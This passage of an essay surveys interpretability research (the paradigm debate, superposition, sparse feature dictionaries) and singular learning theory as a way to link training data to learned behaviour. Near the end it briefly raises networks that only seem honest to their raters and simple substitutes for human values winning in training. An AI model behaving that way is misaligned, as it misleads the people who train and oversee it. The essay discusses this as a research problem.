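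This plan would work best if interpretability already had firm foundations, but people often call it pre-paradigmatic too. Lee Sharkey (2025) disputes the label in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. He argues that the field inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition that models thought with networks of simple units. Interpretability took from them the idea that a network represents things and spreads each representation over many neurons, as well as methods such as switching off part of a network to see what stops working.

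Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. From about 2012, researchers showed that single neurons in image-recognition networks often respond to recognisable things. They then found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which was an anomaly.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Two neurons can hold three features as arrows in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the other two. When only one feature is present, the network reads 1 along its arrow and −½ along the others, and it can treat the negative readings as zero. When two are present, they interfere, and each reads only ½. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together.

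From 2022, a second wave of researchers used this idea to take networks apart. They trained another network to rewrite the activity of the first as a combination of a few directions chosen from a long list, and many of the directions had a clear meaning. But when they made the list longer, one feature often split into several. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, and the results on practical tasks were mixed. Sharkey thinks a crisis in Kuhn's sense began in 2025. His team is trying to break up a network's weights instead of its activity, though he doesn't claim this is a new paradigm yet.

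Sharkey also concedes that interpretability could count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning. One commenter with a background in neuroscience objected that switching off parts of a system is a basic experiment in almost every science, so it is weak evidence of a shared paradigm. Another complained that he had left out a large body of earlier research on explaining machine-learning models. A third wanted to reserve "pre-paradigmatic" for fields without a remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. When another commenter asked what difference the answer should make to researchers, Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure it should change much.

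*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* raises a more serious concern, that the inherited methods may not produce understanding. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested such methods in 2017 on a simulated computer chip whose workings engineers know completely. When they removed transistors one at a time, they found some that only the game Donkey Kong needed. Calling these "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong, because they do simple jobs that have nothing to do with the game. The post also jokes about someone who discovers entropy without having the concept. They see that the quantity rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and decide that it must stand for several unrelated things.

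Superposition is the field's best candidate for an exemplar, since it began with small solved models that other researchers copied and built on. The reviewer of Simon's paper thinks these models have arguably been more productive than all of deep-learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses techniques derived from them. But researchers disagree about what counts as success. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, researchers who judge their work by its practical results have to compete with methods that don't require looking inside the network. Work then survives if it outperforms those methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the network better.

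### From training data to what a network learns

Singular learning theory starts closer to the alignment problem. It is an attempt to relate the data a network learns from to the structure that forms inside it, and that structure to the network's behaviour in new situations. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) wants to use it both to interpret trained models and to choose training data to produce a desired result. He argues from the history of steam engines that preventing disasters takes scientific understanding. The ozone layer supports this better than steam boilers do, because chemists foresaw the damage to it from theory.

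The theory's central formula comes from Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician. Suppose a network could learn any of several solutions to a task from n training examples. In the idealised case of Bayesian inference, where each solution gets the probability that the evidence supports, the most probable solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

nL + c ln n,

where L is its average error on the examples and c measures its complexity. In an ordinary statistical model, c is half the number of adjustable weights. In a neural network it is usually smaller, because many settings of the weights do the same thing. For instance, in the network that multiplies by a and then b, only the product matters, so c is ½ instead of 1.

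The formula implies that a simpler solution can win even if it is less accurate. Suppose a complex solution has c = 50, and a simple one has c = 10 but an average error 0.01 higher. The simple one wins until 0.01n exceeds 40 ln n, at about 43,000 examples. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that this is a danger for alignment, because human values are complicated and a simple substitute may fit the training data almost as well.

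The danger is greatest when the two solutions seldom disagree. If they differ on so few examples that the gap in average error is only 0.0001, the formula favors the simple solution until the dataset reaches about 6.3 million examples. These numbers are invented, but they show how developers worried about rare cases could use the formula to work out how much data they need, and what kind. Developers could also widen the gap by adding more examples on which the solutions disagree.

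Companies don't train networks by Bayesian inference, and it is uncertain how closely ordinary training follows the formula. To apply it to honesty, researchers would first need to distinguish a network that is honest from one that only seems honest to its raters, and then estimate L and c for each.
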